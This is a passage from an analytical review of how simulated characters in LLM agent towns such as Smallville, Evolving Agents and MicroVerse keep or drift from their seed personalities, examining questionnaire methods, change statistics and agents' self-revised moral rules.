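|---|---|---|
| Local politics | Sam Moore's candidacy; John and Tom's political talks | Knew none of the three |
| Medication development | John's wish to make medication easier to get | Did not know John |
| Mathematical patterns in nature | Wolfgang's interest in mathematical music composition, as Maria describes it | Knew Wolfgang |
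| Abigail's art project | Abigail | Did not know Abigail |
| Jennifer Moore's passion for art | Jennifer | Did not know Jennifer |

The last two items almost certainly entered Klaus's memory during the simulation, because he names two people he had not met. The first three are less certain. A sociology student might care about local politics without Sam's influence, and a language model can come up with mathematical patterns in nature by itself. "Medication development" also differs from John's concern, which was getting existing medicine to customers.

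Klaus's character changed only if Abigail's project came to matter to him, since just learning about it is ordinary memory. He did say that it fascinated him, but he also tied the art back to gentrification, so he was extending his old interest more than abandoning it. He still planned his day around finishing his paper, and at ten in the evening he expected to be studying for it. His answer suggests mild drift in his stated interests, with no sign of drift in his conduct. Even that conclusion is tentative, because he was asked what inspired him "right now", which favors recent events.

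### Errors that resemble a change of character

Mei spoke too formally for a wife talking to her husband. She often opened with a formal greeting, asked politely about his day and ended by telling him it was good talking to him as always. But Park and colleagues do not describe her as becoming more formal between the first day and the second. If she spoke this way from the start, the model portrayed her badly throughout, and calling that drift would wrongly imply that she had been warmer at first.

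The lunches are harder to classify. Many residents at first had lunch at the cafe, but some began going to a nearby bar after learning about it, although the designers had meant the bar for meeting later in the day. Park and colleagues attribute this to the growing list of locations the model had to choose from. *Affordable Generative Agents* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes Klaus and Maria as having lunch at Hobbs Cafe by design. If either of them had switched to the bar for good, that would be drift in a habit, whatever the software reason. Park and colleagues don't say which residents switched or whether they went back, but Klaus, at least, still said in his interview that he had lunch at the cafe.

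Other odd behavior came from missing information about places, not from personality. Some residents walked into shops after closing time or entered a dormitory bathroom that was already occupied. Park and colleagues suggest fixing the bathroom problem by describing it as a one-person bathroom.

Several mistakes were failures of retrieval. Rajiv said he hadn't been following the election closely, although he had heard about Sam's candidacy. Tom was unsure whether there was a Valentine's Day party but remembered that he had to discuss the election with Isabella there. Klaus described Wolfgang, his dorm neighbor, as someone he had met recently. In each case the relevant memory was still stored, and a differently worded question might have retrieved it, but an interviewer could think the resident had changed. Choi and colleagues found that the original interview method, which summarized a limited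 set of memories before answering, often omitted critical information. They instead used up to 1,000 unsummarized memories and report much more accurate answers.

The residents also embellished what they knew. Isabella correctly said that Sam was running for mayor, but added that he would make an announcement the next day, which the two had never discussed. Yuriko Yamamoto said that her neighbor Adam Smith had written *Wealth of Nations*. These were false beliefs about other people, not changes in Isabella's or Yuriko's own character. In Yuriko's case, the model's general knowledge overrode her character's limited view. *How Far Are LLMs from Believable AI?* (2023), a benchmark, found a related weakness in simpler tests without a town. Average consistency scores were 0.70 for a version of GPT-3.5 and 0.77 for GPT-4, and models did considerably worse on questions with unknown answers than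 on those with known answers.

One contradiction in the Smallville paper is hard to classify. Tom told Isabella that he didn't like Sam Moore and thought him out of touch with the community. In another conversation, he told John that Sam had been working hard in the community and would get a lot of support. John told a user posing as a reporter that he, Yuriko and Tom had all agreed to vote for Sam. Tom may have changed his mind, or he may have been humoring John, who likes Sam. John may also have embellished. Park and colleagues do not comment on the mismatch or say whether all three conversations come from the same run. Settling the question would take a dated series of Tom's opinions rather than three quotations.

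### Klaus in a cheaper Smallville

Simulating two days of Smallville in 2023 cost thousands of dollars and took several real days. Each resident went through two or three rounds of reflection a day, so only about four to six by the time of the interviews. That left little time for small changes to build up. The simulation also ran on GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than later models.

Yu and colleagues re-ran the town mainly to reduce the cost. Most of their tests used GPT-3.5 Turbo again, and some used GPT-4. For conversations, their version replaced roughly 2,000 tokens (pieces of words) of retrieved memories with a summary of about 100 tokens, plus keywords for each relationship. When a plan closely matched an earlier one, the software reused the stored actions instead of calling the model, so a run could look stable partly because it repeated old behavior.

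They also repeated the 25-question interview with Klaus. He was still a 20-year-old sociology student working on gentrification, but he now also introduced himself as an activist who used music as a form of protest, and he mentioned playing the guitar. Asked for his occupation, he called himself a student, activist and researcher. He said he was most inspired by the intersection of mathematics, poetry and the natural world. The unfamiliar interests, which in the 2023 interview had appeared mainly in his answer about inspiration, now also appeared in his introduction and his answer about his occupation.

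This looks like stronger drift, and the resemblance between the two lists suggests that the first was not due to chance. Still, much of the interview is unreliable. Klaus said he lived alone in a small apartment near campus, then proposed asking his roommate about the bathroom. He remembered the Valentine's Day party as fun, with good food, but also planned to spend part of the evening preparing for it because it was "tomorrow". He may have made up the guitar during the interview too, and might have named a different hobby in a second one.

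Klaus also described his neighbors' interests as overlapping. He said that Ayesha, Wolfgang and Mei each had a senior thesis on Shakespeare, although Mei is a professor. He also believed that Wolfgang was studying the effect of gentrification on poetry, and that Ayesha was connecting gentrification with mathematical patterns in Shakespeare. Wolfgang and Ayesha may really have taken up gentrification, Klaus's own topic, in which case the characters were becoming more alike. Or the software may have merged separate memories while summarizing them, which would have changed only Klaus's picture of his friends. Interviews with Wolfgang and Ayesha would show which happened, but Yu and colleagues published only Klaus's. They cite the interviews as evidence that their changes did not impair the original system's performance, which is a judgment about whether the answers were believable.

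The original memory also led to mistakes, such as Klaus sometimes taking Isabella, the cafe owner, for a fellow student. Yu and colleagues report that the relationship keywords corrected this.

One experiment suggests that the residents' behavior was stable. It counted the types of activity each resident produced over repeated runs of a three-resident version of the town. Eventually new types stopped appearing, and what the residents did stayed close to their profiles. Each run was short and began from the same starting point, so the result shows that a seed description limits what a character does in its first days, but not whether those limits last into a second month. The limits were also easy to loosen. Residents did a wider range of things when the software inserted randomly chosen memories into the prompt. One such memory recorded only that a toilet was idle, and it led Isabella to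 add cleaning the toilet to her party preparations.

### Six runs on a newer model

In 2025, Choi and colleagues re-ran the simulation with GPT-4.1-mini to test whether news of a disease outbreak would make residents avoid each other. They ran three pairs of two-day simulations. Both towns in a pair had the same February 13 until the residents of one read an article about swine flu before bed. The study did not measure drift, but its repeated runs and matched controls show some things that the single 2023 simulation could not.

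Without the flu news, six to eight guests came to the party in each run, compared with five in 2023. Ayesha, Giorgio Rossi, Klaus, Maria and Sam came all three times. If guests had been chosen at random from the 24 residents other than Isabella, fewer than one person would be expected to come all three times. So some residents were more likely to attend than others, and this difference recurred across runs. The cause could be a sociable disposition, but it could equally be where they lived and whom they met. Maria, for example, already knew Isabella.

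The flu news sharply changed how residents behaved. On February 14, those who had read it spent an average of 30 minutes in the cafe, shops, bar and park, compared with 113 minutes in the matching towns. Average party attendance fell from 7.33 to 1.33, and Isabella postponed the party in two of the three runs. On a seven-point questionnaire about social motives, the average wish to belong to a group fell only from 6.29 to 6.10 and the wish for independence rose from 3.11 to 3.39, but concern about avoiding disease rose from 3.48 to 6.26.

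This pattern makes sense by ordinary standards of personality, since sociable people can stay home during an epidemic without becoming unsociable. But the averages cover the whole town, so they can't show whether individual residents changed. The questionnaire scores may also have stayed steady because the model tends to give similar answers to such questions for every character.

The published interviews give some reason to suspect this. When asked about the swine flu, Ryan Park and Sam both began with the same sentence, saying that the situation was definitely a concern for them. Most of the others quoted alongside them said nearly the same, though the wording of the question encouraged it. Eddy was the exception, ending all three of his answers with "yo", which none of the other six did. His manner of speech was at least distinct at the end of the second day, though it may not have been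 at the beginning.

Choi and colleagues also changed the software in ways that complicate a comparison with 2023. They made the model reason step by step before nearly every decision and forced its output into a fixed format. They found that without the fixed format, the model often made mistakes that triggered preset fallback actions, such as a visit to the park. A visit triggered this way is not evidence that the character likes the outdoors.

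They interviewed the residents only at the end of February 14, and Park and colleagues had also waited until the end of their run. GPT-4.1-mini had produced the residents' behavior and memories, but a different model, GPT-4.1, used those memories to answer the interview questions on the residents' behalf.

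## What did later small towns find when they measured personality?

In *Evolving Agents* (2024), Li, Li and colleagues scored three residents of a simulated town on the same personality questionnaire for each of seven days, which provided the early baseline that the Smallville studies lacked. The scores changed a lot, but the questionnaire had given erratic results at first, and the procedure used to make them more consistent could have created some of the reported differences. Later studies, most of them without a town, give a better idea of how much scores vary because of the test alone and how much they vary in real people.

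### A town built for change

Li and colleagues wanted characters who develop, so that product designers could watch imaginary users change. Their town has ten residents and runs on GPT-4 models. Each resident's description has five parts: basic facts (such as age and profession), current state, Big Five traits, inner conflicts, and preferences (including goals, daily routine and hobbies). Only the basic facts are permanent. Each day the model draws "insights" from the resident's experiences and then rewrites the other four parts in turn. In Smallville, by contrast, no experience could remove a resident's trait adjectives.

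The inner conflicts give the changes a direction from the start. Benjamin, a computer science student, is introverted and wants to become more sociable. Isabella, who is not the cafe owner from Smallville, is torn between other people's expectations and her own wishes. If Benjamin becomes more outgoing, that isn't simply drift, because his seed description already included the wish to be more sociable.

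The questionnaire was the BFI-44, which scores the Big Five traits from answers to 44 short statements about oneself, such as being talkative. Li and colleagues gave it to Benjamin, Isabella and a writer named Sophia. In an ablation, the same three residents lived for seven days without the insights or the daily rewriting. For both versions, Li and colleagues calculated how much the trait scores changed from one day to the next and how much the residents' plans differed between days.

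| | Benjamin | Isabella | Sophia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average daily change in trait scores, full system | 4.37 | 6.52 | 6.77 |
| Average daily change in trait scores, ablation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average distance between days' plans, full system | 2.152 | 2.293 | 1.949 |
| Average distance between days' plans, ablation | 1.742 | 1.416 | 1.474 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the full system makes personalities evolve. The contrast with the zeros depends heavily on how the model filled in the questionnaires, so it may be less decisive than it looks.

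### Seven questionnaires side by side

At first the results varied significantly from one attempt to the next, even when the researchers kept a resident's state the same. They decided the model lacked a standard for comparison, so they had it fill in the questionnaires for several days together and told it to focus on the differences between the days.

That instruction implies that there are differences to find. The software rewrites Benjamin's description every day, so the wording will rarely be the same twice. Suppose one day's text describes him as reserved and the next day's says that he prefers small groups. A model that saw only one text at a time might give him the same rating for both, but a model that saw both and was told to look for differences might rate them differently. It may also recognize the days as a sequence and interpret seven slightly different descriptions as personal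 growth.

The zeros in the ablation don't rule this out. Without the rewriting, the description stays the same all week, so the model was presumably comparing seven copies of one text. The zeros show that the procedure's scores don't vary at random when the descriptions are identical, but not how it would score seven differently worded descriptions of an unchanged Benjamin, which is the comparison needed here.

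They also suggest that the model answered mainly from the description. In the ablation, the residents still made plans, acted and formed memories, yet their scores did not change. The questionnaire therefore seems to have measured how the software rewrote that description. It would probably have missed a change developing only in a resident's memories.

### What the change scores add up

The formula takes the absolute difference between each day's score and the next, and averages it over the five traits and the six steps between seven days:

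average daily change = (sum of all |next day's score − this day's score|) / (5 × 6)

Because the formula uses absolute values, it measures how much a score moves each day, not its net change over the week. If a trait score goes 20, 26, 20, 26, 20, 26, 20, the average daily change is 6, even though the score ends where it began. A steady climb from 20 to 26 over the same week averages only 1, even though the resident has changed. A large average could therefore come from a resident whose scores fluctuate around the same level all week.

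Li and colleagues don't state the scoring scale. The usual BFI-44 trait score is the average of answers from 1 to 5, but such a score can't change by more than 4 points, so an average change of 4.37 is impossible on that scale. They may have added up the answers instead, or converted the scores to run from 0 to 100. The traits have between 8 and 10 statements each, or 8.8 on average, which allows a rough conversion back to the five-point scale:

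| If the scores were | Benjamin | Isabella | Sophia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of answers | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Percentages of the scale | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.27 |

If they were sums, some of the movement must have canceled out. The five trait scales would then have a combined length of 176 points, which is the most the traits could have moved without reversing direction. Sophia's total movement over the week was 30 × 6.77, or about 203 points, and Isabella's was about 196.

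Random error alone can also produce a large average. Suppose that a resident's true score never changes, but each day's measurement has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation s. The difference between two such measurements has a standard deviation of s√2, and the average size of a normal variable centered on zero is √(2/π) times its standard deviation. This gives

average daily change = 2s/√π ≈ 1.13s

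Benjamin's 4.37 could then arise with no real change if s were about 3.9. s would have to be about 5.8 for Isabella's score and about 6.0 for Sophia's.

Whether errors of that size are plausible depends on the scale. For Benjamin, 3.9 points would be about 0.44 on the five-point scale if the scores were sums, and about 0.15 if they were percentages. In *Do AI Personas Grow?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had eight newer models fill in the same questionnaire twice in character, with nothing happening in between. The two sets of trait scores differed by 0.025 to 0.080 points on average, or an s of at most about 0.07. But Wang, Wang and colleagues used the least random setting for the answers, while Li and colleagues say their own repeat results varied widely and don't publish the figures.

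The calculation also assumes that each questionnaire is filled in separately. Filling them in side by side links the errors of different days, and in the ablation it apparently removed those errors. Benjamin's 4.37 may well reflect more than random error, but its size alone isn't enough to establish that or to distinguish a changed personality from reworded text.

All three residents became less neurotic over the week. If a trait only fluctuates at random, three people will all move in the same direction one time in four. With five independent traits, the chance of this happening on at least one is 1 − 0.75⁵, or about 76 percent. The fall in neuroticism is more credible than a random match because Li and colleagues have a reason to expect it, the positive bias of language models. They warn that this bias could eventually make residents more alike, but three falling scores don't show that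 this is happening unless the differences between the residents also shrink.

### How little it takes to move a questionnaire

*Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality through Social Interactions in LLM-Based Communities* (Takata, Masumori and Ikegami, 2024) started with ten agents that had no personality or memories. The agents moved around an empty grid, exchanged messages with anyone nearby and kept a running summary of their situation. They took a 93-question version of the Myers-Briggs test, which sorts people into 16 types, before the first step and after the hundredth. Nine agents first tested as INFJ and one as INTJ. By the end, the ten agents tested as five other types.

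In the opening test, eight of the agents, with almost identical prompts, gave identical answers to every question. Random word choice is therefore unlikely to explain all the later differences, and what the agents had written into their summaries probably contributed.

But the other two agents answered slightly differently at the start, when the agents differed only in name and position on the grid, and for one of them this was enough to give it a different type. Myers-Briggs splits each of its four scales in the middle, so small differences can change an agent's type, and these agents began close to the middle on three of the scales. The change from two types to five is therefore good evidence that the agents' answers diverged, but weaker evidence that they had acquired distinct personalities. It also wasn't the kind of drift that matters for John Lin, since these agents had no seed personality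 to lose.

### Changes in the residents' plans

The plans in *Evolving Agents* are a useful second measure because they don't depend on a questionnaire. The software has each resident choose from a fixed set of goals, such as learning, relaxation and exercise. Li and colleagues counted the goals in each day's plan and calculated the distance between every pair of days:

distance = √(sum of squared differences in the counts)

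If Isabella replaces one study session with one outing, one count falls by 1 and another rises by 1, so the distance is √2, or about 1.41. Her average was 1.416 in the ablation, which means two of her days typically differed by about one such swap, and 2.293 in the full system, or between two and three swaps. Sophia went from about one swap in the ablation to about two in the full system, and Benjamin's plans changed least.

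This comparison has the baseline that the questionnaires lacked, because the ablation measures how much a resident's days vary when the personality description stays fixed. All three residents varied more in the full system. The two planning prompts differed only in whether the software had updated the personality, so the updates probably caused the extra variation. But one run with three residents can't show how reliable the effect is.

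It is less clear that changed traits were responsible. The planning prompt includes the full text of a resident's preferences but only summaries of the other parts of the description, so a rewritten routine or hobby could alter the plan directly, even if the resident had not become more extraverted. Sophia's trait scores moved most, but she had the smallest average distance between days in the full system. That average covers all pairs of days, so it doesn't distinguish gradual change from day-to-day variety. If Sophia had been drifting, her seventh day should have resembled her first less than her second day did.

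### Judges who found real life unconvincing

Thirty people also read text logs covering three consecutive days and ranked four versions by how humanlike the growth of personality and behavior seemed. The version that recorded real human life ranked last.

| Version | TrueSkill rating |
|---|---|
| Full system | 29.89 |
| Without the emotional, insight and growth parts | 23.18 |
| The same, with a simpler character description | 22.95 |
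| Real human behavior | 21.16 |

Readers who ranked the human log lowest said its behavior and personality were too stable. Li and colleagues acknowledge that real people don't change much in three days, and say their human actor had a steady mood and a rather mundane life. The bottom three versions did not differ significantly from one another, so the result doesn't show that the human was less convincing than the simplified agents. The full system did significantly better than all three.

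The instructions probably contributed. Li and colleagues asked the judges to give less weight to the passage of time and to focus on whether the development itself was believable. But the main reason to find the steady log realistic was that three days is a short time for a personality to change. The judges were also ranking growth, and the human had shown almost none.

Two of the ratings, 29.89 and 22.95, match the Smallville ratings for the full system and the crowdworkers to the second decimal place. That would be a strange coincidence with different judges and different material, so the exact figures deserve some caution. Still, the readers' explanations show that a designer who improves a town by asking people what seems lifelike could reward residents for changing much faster than real people do.

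### Staying in character for a day

The raters in *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent* used nearly the opposite standard. They rated an agent highly for persona consistency if its behavior fitted its stated personality, and their instructions included an example of failure in which an introvert starts a conversation with a stranger. By that rule, Benjamin would lose points for achieving his goal.

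The eight residents received random Big Five traits and lived in the town from six in the morning until midnight. Six had jobs, and two were unemployed newcomers. Only the complete system ran for the whole day. To compare versions, the researchers picked three scenes (an interview, a confession and a coffee tasting) and had three raters score each version from 0 to 5.

| Version | Persona consistency | Variety of behavior | Credibility |
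|---|---|---|---|
| Smallville-style agent | 3.46 | 2.73 | 4.21 |
| With lasting moods | 3.67 | 2.88 | 4.37 |
| With imagined past and future scenes | 3.33 | 2.98 | 4.42 |
| With thoughts about its own personality | 4.83 | 2.80 | 4.48 |
| With mind-wandering | 3.50 | 3.93 | 4.27 |
| Complete system | 4.83 | 3.89 | 4.57 |

Only one addition made a large difference to consistency. It has the agent consider whether particular words describe its personality, and think about its own behavior and other people's state of mind. Agents with this addition were better at presenting their strengths in the interview. They may have acted more in character, but they may also have talked about their character more, which would make a rater's job easier.

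The version that imagined other scenes had the lowest consistency score but one of the higher credibility scores, which also suggests that consistency and credibility are separate qualities. The complete system was both consistent and varied, so characters can be stable without being repetitive.

These ratings cover short scenes and don't measure change over time. An agent that behaved like an introvert in all three scenes might still become outgoing within a week. The researchers also chose as raters the graduate students from their own laboratory whose ratings agreed best, which makes the reported agreement less impressive.

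### How much do people change?

Wang and colleagues compare simulated characters with research on real people after major events such as a promotion, a divorce or retirement. They use estimates that a person's average score on a Big Five trait shifts by 0.05 to 0.20 standard deviations after such an event. This is 0.035 to 0.14 points on the five-point scale, where the standard deviation is about 0.7. Changing one answer by one point moves a trait score by 0.10 to 0.125 points, so even the largest of these shifts is little more than one changed answer per person.

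Benjamin's average daily change was 0.17 or 0.50 on the same scale, depending on how his scores were calculated. These figures aren't strictly comparable with the human averages, because increases and decreases cancel out in the human averages but both add to Benjamin's average. But Benjamin's scores changed that much from one day to the next, while the human studies follow people for months or years.

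Wang and colleagues wrote 100 personas, covering two genders, five world regions and ten personality types, and had 11 language models play them without a town or a memory stream. Each persona filled in the questionnaire. Then, in a new conversation, it read a sentence or two about a life event, wrote a few sentences about its feelings and filled in the questionnaire again. The 11 events and five traits made 55 combinations. For 27 of them, a 2017 review by the psychologist Jule Specht gives a definite direction of change in people.

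The personas' personalities changed, but in no particular relation to the human findings. In a typical combination, between 44 and 84 percent of a model's personas changed by more than 0.1 points where people are known to change, and between 42 and 82 percent did where people are not known to change. Across all models, the dominant direction of change was right for 14 of the 27 combinations, about what chance would produce. Most models did well on starting a job and being promoted. All of them got retirement wrong. People tend to become less conscientious when they retire, but the personas mostly became more conscientious.

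Some of these mismatches may come from errors in the human findings used for comparison, given Oeltjen and Kandler's doubts about earlier research on life events. Retirement is a stronger case of model error than most because every model made the same mistake and a separate study of retirees supports the direction of change reported in humans.

### Size and variety of the changes

Wang and colleagues also report that only 11 to 16 percent of the personas' changes were within the human range of 0.035 to 0.14 points. But that range describes group averages, and individuals vary far more, so the test can't distinguish a badly calibrated model from a realistic one. If people's changes were normally distributed around the middle of the range with a standard deviation of 0.5, the low end of the human spread that the benchmark assumes, only about 8 percent of real people would fall within the range.

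Their finding that the personas reacted too uniformly is more persuasive. For a given event and trait, the standard deviation of the personas' changes was typically only 0.19 points. Wang and colleagues put the human figure at 0.5 to 0.8, three to four times as high. An outgoing and a shy persona reacted to a divorce in much the same way, and neither gender nor region made a measurable difference.

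That probably overstates the gap, since 0.5 to 0.8 looks like the spread of people's trait scores at one time and not of their changes. The two are related by

spread of changes = spread of scores × √(2(1 − r))

where r is the correlation between the two tests, assuming the spread of scores stays the same. With a spread of 0.7 and a correlation of 0.8, chosen here for illustration, people's changes would have a standard deviation of 0.44. Some of that would come from people answering inconsistently. The personas would still be much more uniform than people, but by a factor nearer two.

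The benchmark's main advantage over *Evolving Agents* is that it checks its measurements, and these checks show that the trait scores did respond to the event. After an event and a written reaction, the scores moved by 0.100 to 0.237 points on average, 1.6 to 9 times as much as in the repeat test with no event. When the event was reworded, the average change kept the same direction in at least 80 percent of the combinations.

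Asking a persona to write about its feelings made surprisingly little difference to its scores. In three of the eight models used for these checks, the scores moved slightly more when the persona only learned of the event than when it also wrote a reaction. In a town the reaction might matter more, because the software could store it and retrieve it later, when the event no longer appeared in the prompt.

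After three unrelated questions about scheduling, the weather and office supplies, 63 to 85 percent of the clear changes were still in the same direction. But the event and the persona's reaction were earlier in the same conversation, so this doesn't show whether a change would last into another day.

Changes in the personas' questionnaire scores also had little effect on what they chose to do. Wang and colleagues gave the personas ten practical decisions, two for each trait, before and after the event. The correlation between changes in questionnaire scores and changes in decisions ranged from 0.003 to 0.105, so a persona that rated itself as more conscientious after retiring was hardly more likely to make conscientious choices.

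### Good days and bad days

A character with fixed traits should still have good and bad days. *Benchmarking Psychological Dynamics in Generative Agents* (Vaid and Whillans, 2026) tested this over six workdays with 300 simulated employees who had fixed Big Five traits but did not live in a shared town. One model wrote an account of each employee's day, and other models used the accounts to rate the employee's engagement, creativity, trust in the team and sense of safety in speaking up.

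Of the 34 models that completed the task, 26 reproduced the human balance between differences among people and variation within one person. But the variation within each simulated employee had little to do with what happened to them. The correlation between a day's circumstances and that day's ratings was about 0.05, compared with 0.20 to 0.70 in people.

The ratings were steady, with a reliability of 0.97 out of 1 when the models rated the same accounts again. Vaid and Whillans conclude that the weak connection comes from the simulation and not from the rating procedure. But it might come from the accounts. All the models read the same ones, so if their author had understated the effects of a bad day, every model's ratings would show the same weak connection.

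This is a reason not to treat a steady average as proof that a simulated resident is a realistic character. A resident could vary by about the right amount from day to day and still hardly react to a quarrel or a success.

### Questionnaires for frozen copies

By November 2026, researchers could test agents in a running simulation without adding the test to the agents' memories. Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, placed 50 agents in a small social-media world with a public feed, private messages and group chats. Each agent had a fixed description and wrote its own memories. At 11 points over 65 hours, the software saved a complete copy of every agent, and the copies took a large set of personality tests outside the world. The researchers ran the world ten times from the same starting point.

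They mainly studied who kept talking to whom, but they also used the tests to see how much of a character depended on its memories. To test this, they added an agent with a strongly authoritarian description to a separate world. It scored far from the other agents at repeated checkpoints, averaging about 14 standard deviations outside the group. This suggests that an extreme character can persist, although the agent had stopped communicating before the end and so had few new experiences to change it.

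Alisch and colleagues then gave copies of 20 ordinary agents the authoritarian agent's memories but kept the ordinary agents' own descriptions. The copies' test results moved about 60 percent of the way toward the authoritarian agent's. Giving them the authoritarian agent's description and keeping their own memories had almost the same effect, though the effect of memory was larger by about a tenth.

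A fixed seed description therefore does not guarantee a stable character, because memories can outweigh it. This is less of a concern under normal conditions, where an agent's description influences the memories it writes, so they will often support the character it started with. In all 20 cases, the experiment replaced all of an agent's memories at once with those of the same authoritarian agent, whose character was extremely different. A resident who gradually absorbs the opinions of fairly similar neighbors would presumably change much less.

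The effect also extended to behavior. The researchers restarted the authoritarian agent's world after swapping the memories and conversation histories of a few agents. An ordinary agent given the silent authoritarian's history, with its own description unchanged, took no actions over the next 24 hours, while its unaltered copy took 49.

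## Do agents that can rewrite their own profile change their stated values?

The agents in Alisch and colleagues' social-media world could gain new memories but could not edit their own profiles. In MicroVerse, the 2026 simulation by Ng and colleagues, agents can do both. In the better recorded of two MicroVerse studies, only 8 of 75 agents changed their profiles. In the longer study, agents added 111 moral rules, most commonly promises not to deceive themselves. Neither study established whether any agent behaved differently afterward.

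### A desert instead of a town

MicroVerse's agents have much the same kind of memory and reflection as Smallville's residents, but they have to survive in a desert of 50 by 50 cells. An agent sees two cells in every direction, which is 1 percent of the map. It uses 1, 2 or 3 units of water each turn, depending on the run, and more if it moves or acts. An agent that runs out of water dies permanently.

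The Atmospheric Siphon, a machine at the center, produces about 37 units of water a turn, and agents must stand on it or next to it to draw any. To stay alive, the 25 agents together need at least 25, 50 or 75 units a turn, depending on the condition. In the condition with the lowest need, which Ng and colleagues call the control, the Siphon could just about supply everyone if they could all reach it. But in every condition, Ng and colleagues tell the agents in the standing instructions that there is less water than people need.

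On each turn an agent chooses one of eight actions: move, wait, consume, scavenge, talk, trade, attack, or signal a friendly or hostile stance. The researchers wrote 25 characters in five groups:

| Group | Agents | Example | One thing the example will not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deeply helpful | 4 | Veyra, a medic | Refuse aid to the dying |
| Helpful but pragmatic | 4 | Senne, a mapmaker's apprentice | Sell a false map |
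| Neutral | 6 | Vos, a drifter | Kill someone who is already walking away |
| Self-interested | 4 | Hale, a water trader | Seize by force what he can sell |
| Ruthless | 7 | Vell, a poisoner | Kill a child |

Ng and colleagues call these rules moral boundaries. Every character starts with one or two except Mire, a ruthless drifter who has none.

### Two profiles for each agent

A MicroVerse agent's profile contains a backstory, core values, moral boundaries, a personality description and goals. The software keeps the original unchanged and gives the agent a copy it may edit. Both versions appear in the prompt on every turn, so if the copy changes, forgetting the original can't be the reason. John Lin's seed facts, by contrast, could drop out of his prompt when newer memories outranked them.

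As in Smallville, an agent reflects once importance ratings add up to a threshold. Here, though, the agents decide what to record and rate it themselves, again from 1 to 10. The reflection prompt contains both profiles and the most important notes, and the agent can then revise its current profile or leave it alone. The prompt includes an instruction to revise only if the agent's experiences have genuinely changed it, and a note that most reflections change nothing.

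The rating scale gives moral events more weight in this process. An ordinary move scores 3, coming to the edge of a core boundary scores 9, and betraying or upholding a central value scores 10. An agent that faces moral dilemmas will therefore reach the threshold faster than one that spends weeks finding water, and will then reflect mainly on those dilemmas.

The software also saves each agent's profile on a schedule, whether or not the agent has revised it, and saves a final copy for every agent, including those that died. If researchers kept only revised profiles, every profile in their data would show a change. The schedule worked properly only in the second study, which saved profiles every five turns. The first study's records come mainly from moments when an agent revised its profile.

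### What the agents added

The first study was a pilot of nine runs of up to 300 turns each, with three runs at each level of water cost. Claude Haiku 4.5 played all the characters, and the reflection threshold was 60. Of the 111 boundaries that agents added, 27 (24 percent) were about self-deception. Ng and colleagues describe this theme as unprompted because the word does not appear in the instructions.

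The 111 lines are much weaker evidence than 111 separate decisions would be, because the same 25 characters appeared in all nine runs and one agent could return to the same theme in several revisions. The researchers also chose the category after seeing the results, and only one person checked the coding.

Simply counting an agent's boundaries, the things it says it would not do, can be misleading. In one run at the lowest water cost, the ruthless agents went from seven boundaries in total to 16. After Ng and colleagues merged close paraphrases and sorted the remaining boundaries by subject, the net gain in boundaries protecting other people was one. Mire, who began with no boundaries, added five, but four of them were about Mire or had no moral content.

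To recognize a paraphrase, the software compares an old line with a new one:

word overlap = words found in both lines / different words found in either line

Dross, another ruthless agent, began with a rule against killing anyone who was no threat to him. Changing "kill" to "kill or harm" leaves 11 of 13 words the same, an overlap of 0.85. The software counts this as one revised rule because the overlap is at least 0.8 and a second test, which compares the sequence of the text, gives a similar result. A paraphrase in different words would fail the tests and count as one deletion and one addition, which would raise any count of additions but leave the net figure unchanged.

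The sorting relied on key phrases, with corrections by hand. Without those corrections, Hale's rule against seizing by force what he can sell would count as protecting others because it contains "by force", and a helpful engineer's rule against poisoning a well would count as self-directed or non-moral because it contains none of the phrases. Some totals were as small as one, so a second coder could easily have reached a different result.

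The wording of the rules also makes agents appear to improve morally. Every boundary in the original profiles begins with "I will not", so an agent that becomes kinder can add another, but one that becomes crueler would usually have to delete one. It is therefore risky to treat a list of additions as evidence that agents became more moral.

### Hale revises himself five times

Hale made his fortune by buying water in the wet season and selling it at extortionate prices in the dry season. His profile describes him as "constitutionally allergic to charity". In six of the nine pilot runs, he died before he first reflected. In one of the other three, he revised his profile five times but never completed a trade.

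In his revisions, he increasingly distinguished being busy from behaving differently. He wrote that he had to acknowledge when he failed his boundaries, and that he had failed them through "reorganization, not through clear choice". Later he used the term "search-theater" for appearing to search without searching effectively. In his personality description at the end, he called himself "capable of self-deception" and wrote that he was learning to tell reorganization from actual change.

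Hale may have had little to confess, though this sounds like a dishonest man facing the truth about himself. The model may have written a moral explanation for a practical problem, since even a diligent trader could easily fail under MicroVerse's rules. To trade, both parties must be on neighboring cells, choose to trade on the same turn, name each other and submit exactly matching terms. Each message takes a turn to arrive, and a trader can see only two cells away.

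The log could help settle this because it stores any intention, such as looking for a buyer, that an agent states along with its action. A researcher could check whether Hale explored new cells on the turns when he said he intended to search. If he did, he was unfair to accuse himself of "search-theater".

The revisions that Ng and colleagues describe do not make Hale more generous either. Someone can admit to fooling himself and still charge whatever frightened people will pay. Hale's description of himself clearly drifted from the original in how he judged his own honesty, but it showed no sign of a new concern for his customers.

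### A higher threshold means fewer revisions

The second study varied the reflection threshold. Ng and colleagues ran the world once at each of three settings, for 40 turns.

| Threshold | Agents that revised their profile, out of 25 | Average turn of first revision | Net new rules protecting others, ruthless agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 | 18.6 | +2 |
| 80 | 2 | 27.0 | +2 |
| 150 | 1 | 35.0 | 0 |

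Much of this pattern follows from the number of importance points each setting requires. An agent needs to average one point per turn to reach 40 by the end of the run, but 3.75 to reach 150. The only agent to revise itself at the highest setting did so on turn 35, so it must have averaged at least about 4.3 points per turn. A 4 on the scale means "somewhat notable", so the agent either had an unusually eventful run or rated its experiences generously.

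The threshold therefore affects which agents reconsider themselves and how soon. The same threshold can produce regular reflection in one world and almost none in another. Smallville also used 150, but its residents recorded enough events to pass it two or three times a day.

The 67 unchanged profiles are not enough to conclude that agents hold firmly to their values. Some of those agents may have considered a change and rejected it, while others never reached the threshold. Forty turns is also short, less than a seventh of the pilot's maximum.

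The results support the paper's cautious discussion section more than its abstract, which describes the direction of drift as robust to the threshold. The two gains of +2 came from runs in which few agents revised anything, five in one run and two in the other. The third run produced no new rules of this kind, so it can't confirm the direction. The four deeply helpful agents had no net change in such rules at any setting, but they were fewer than the seven ruthless agents, and their original profiles already contained such rules.

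### Thirst, training or the prompt

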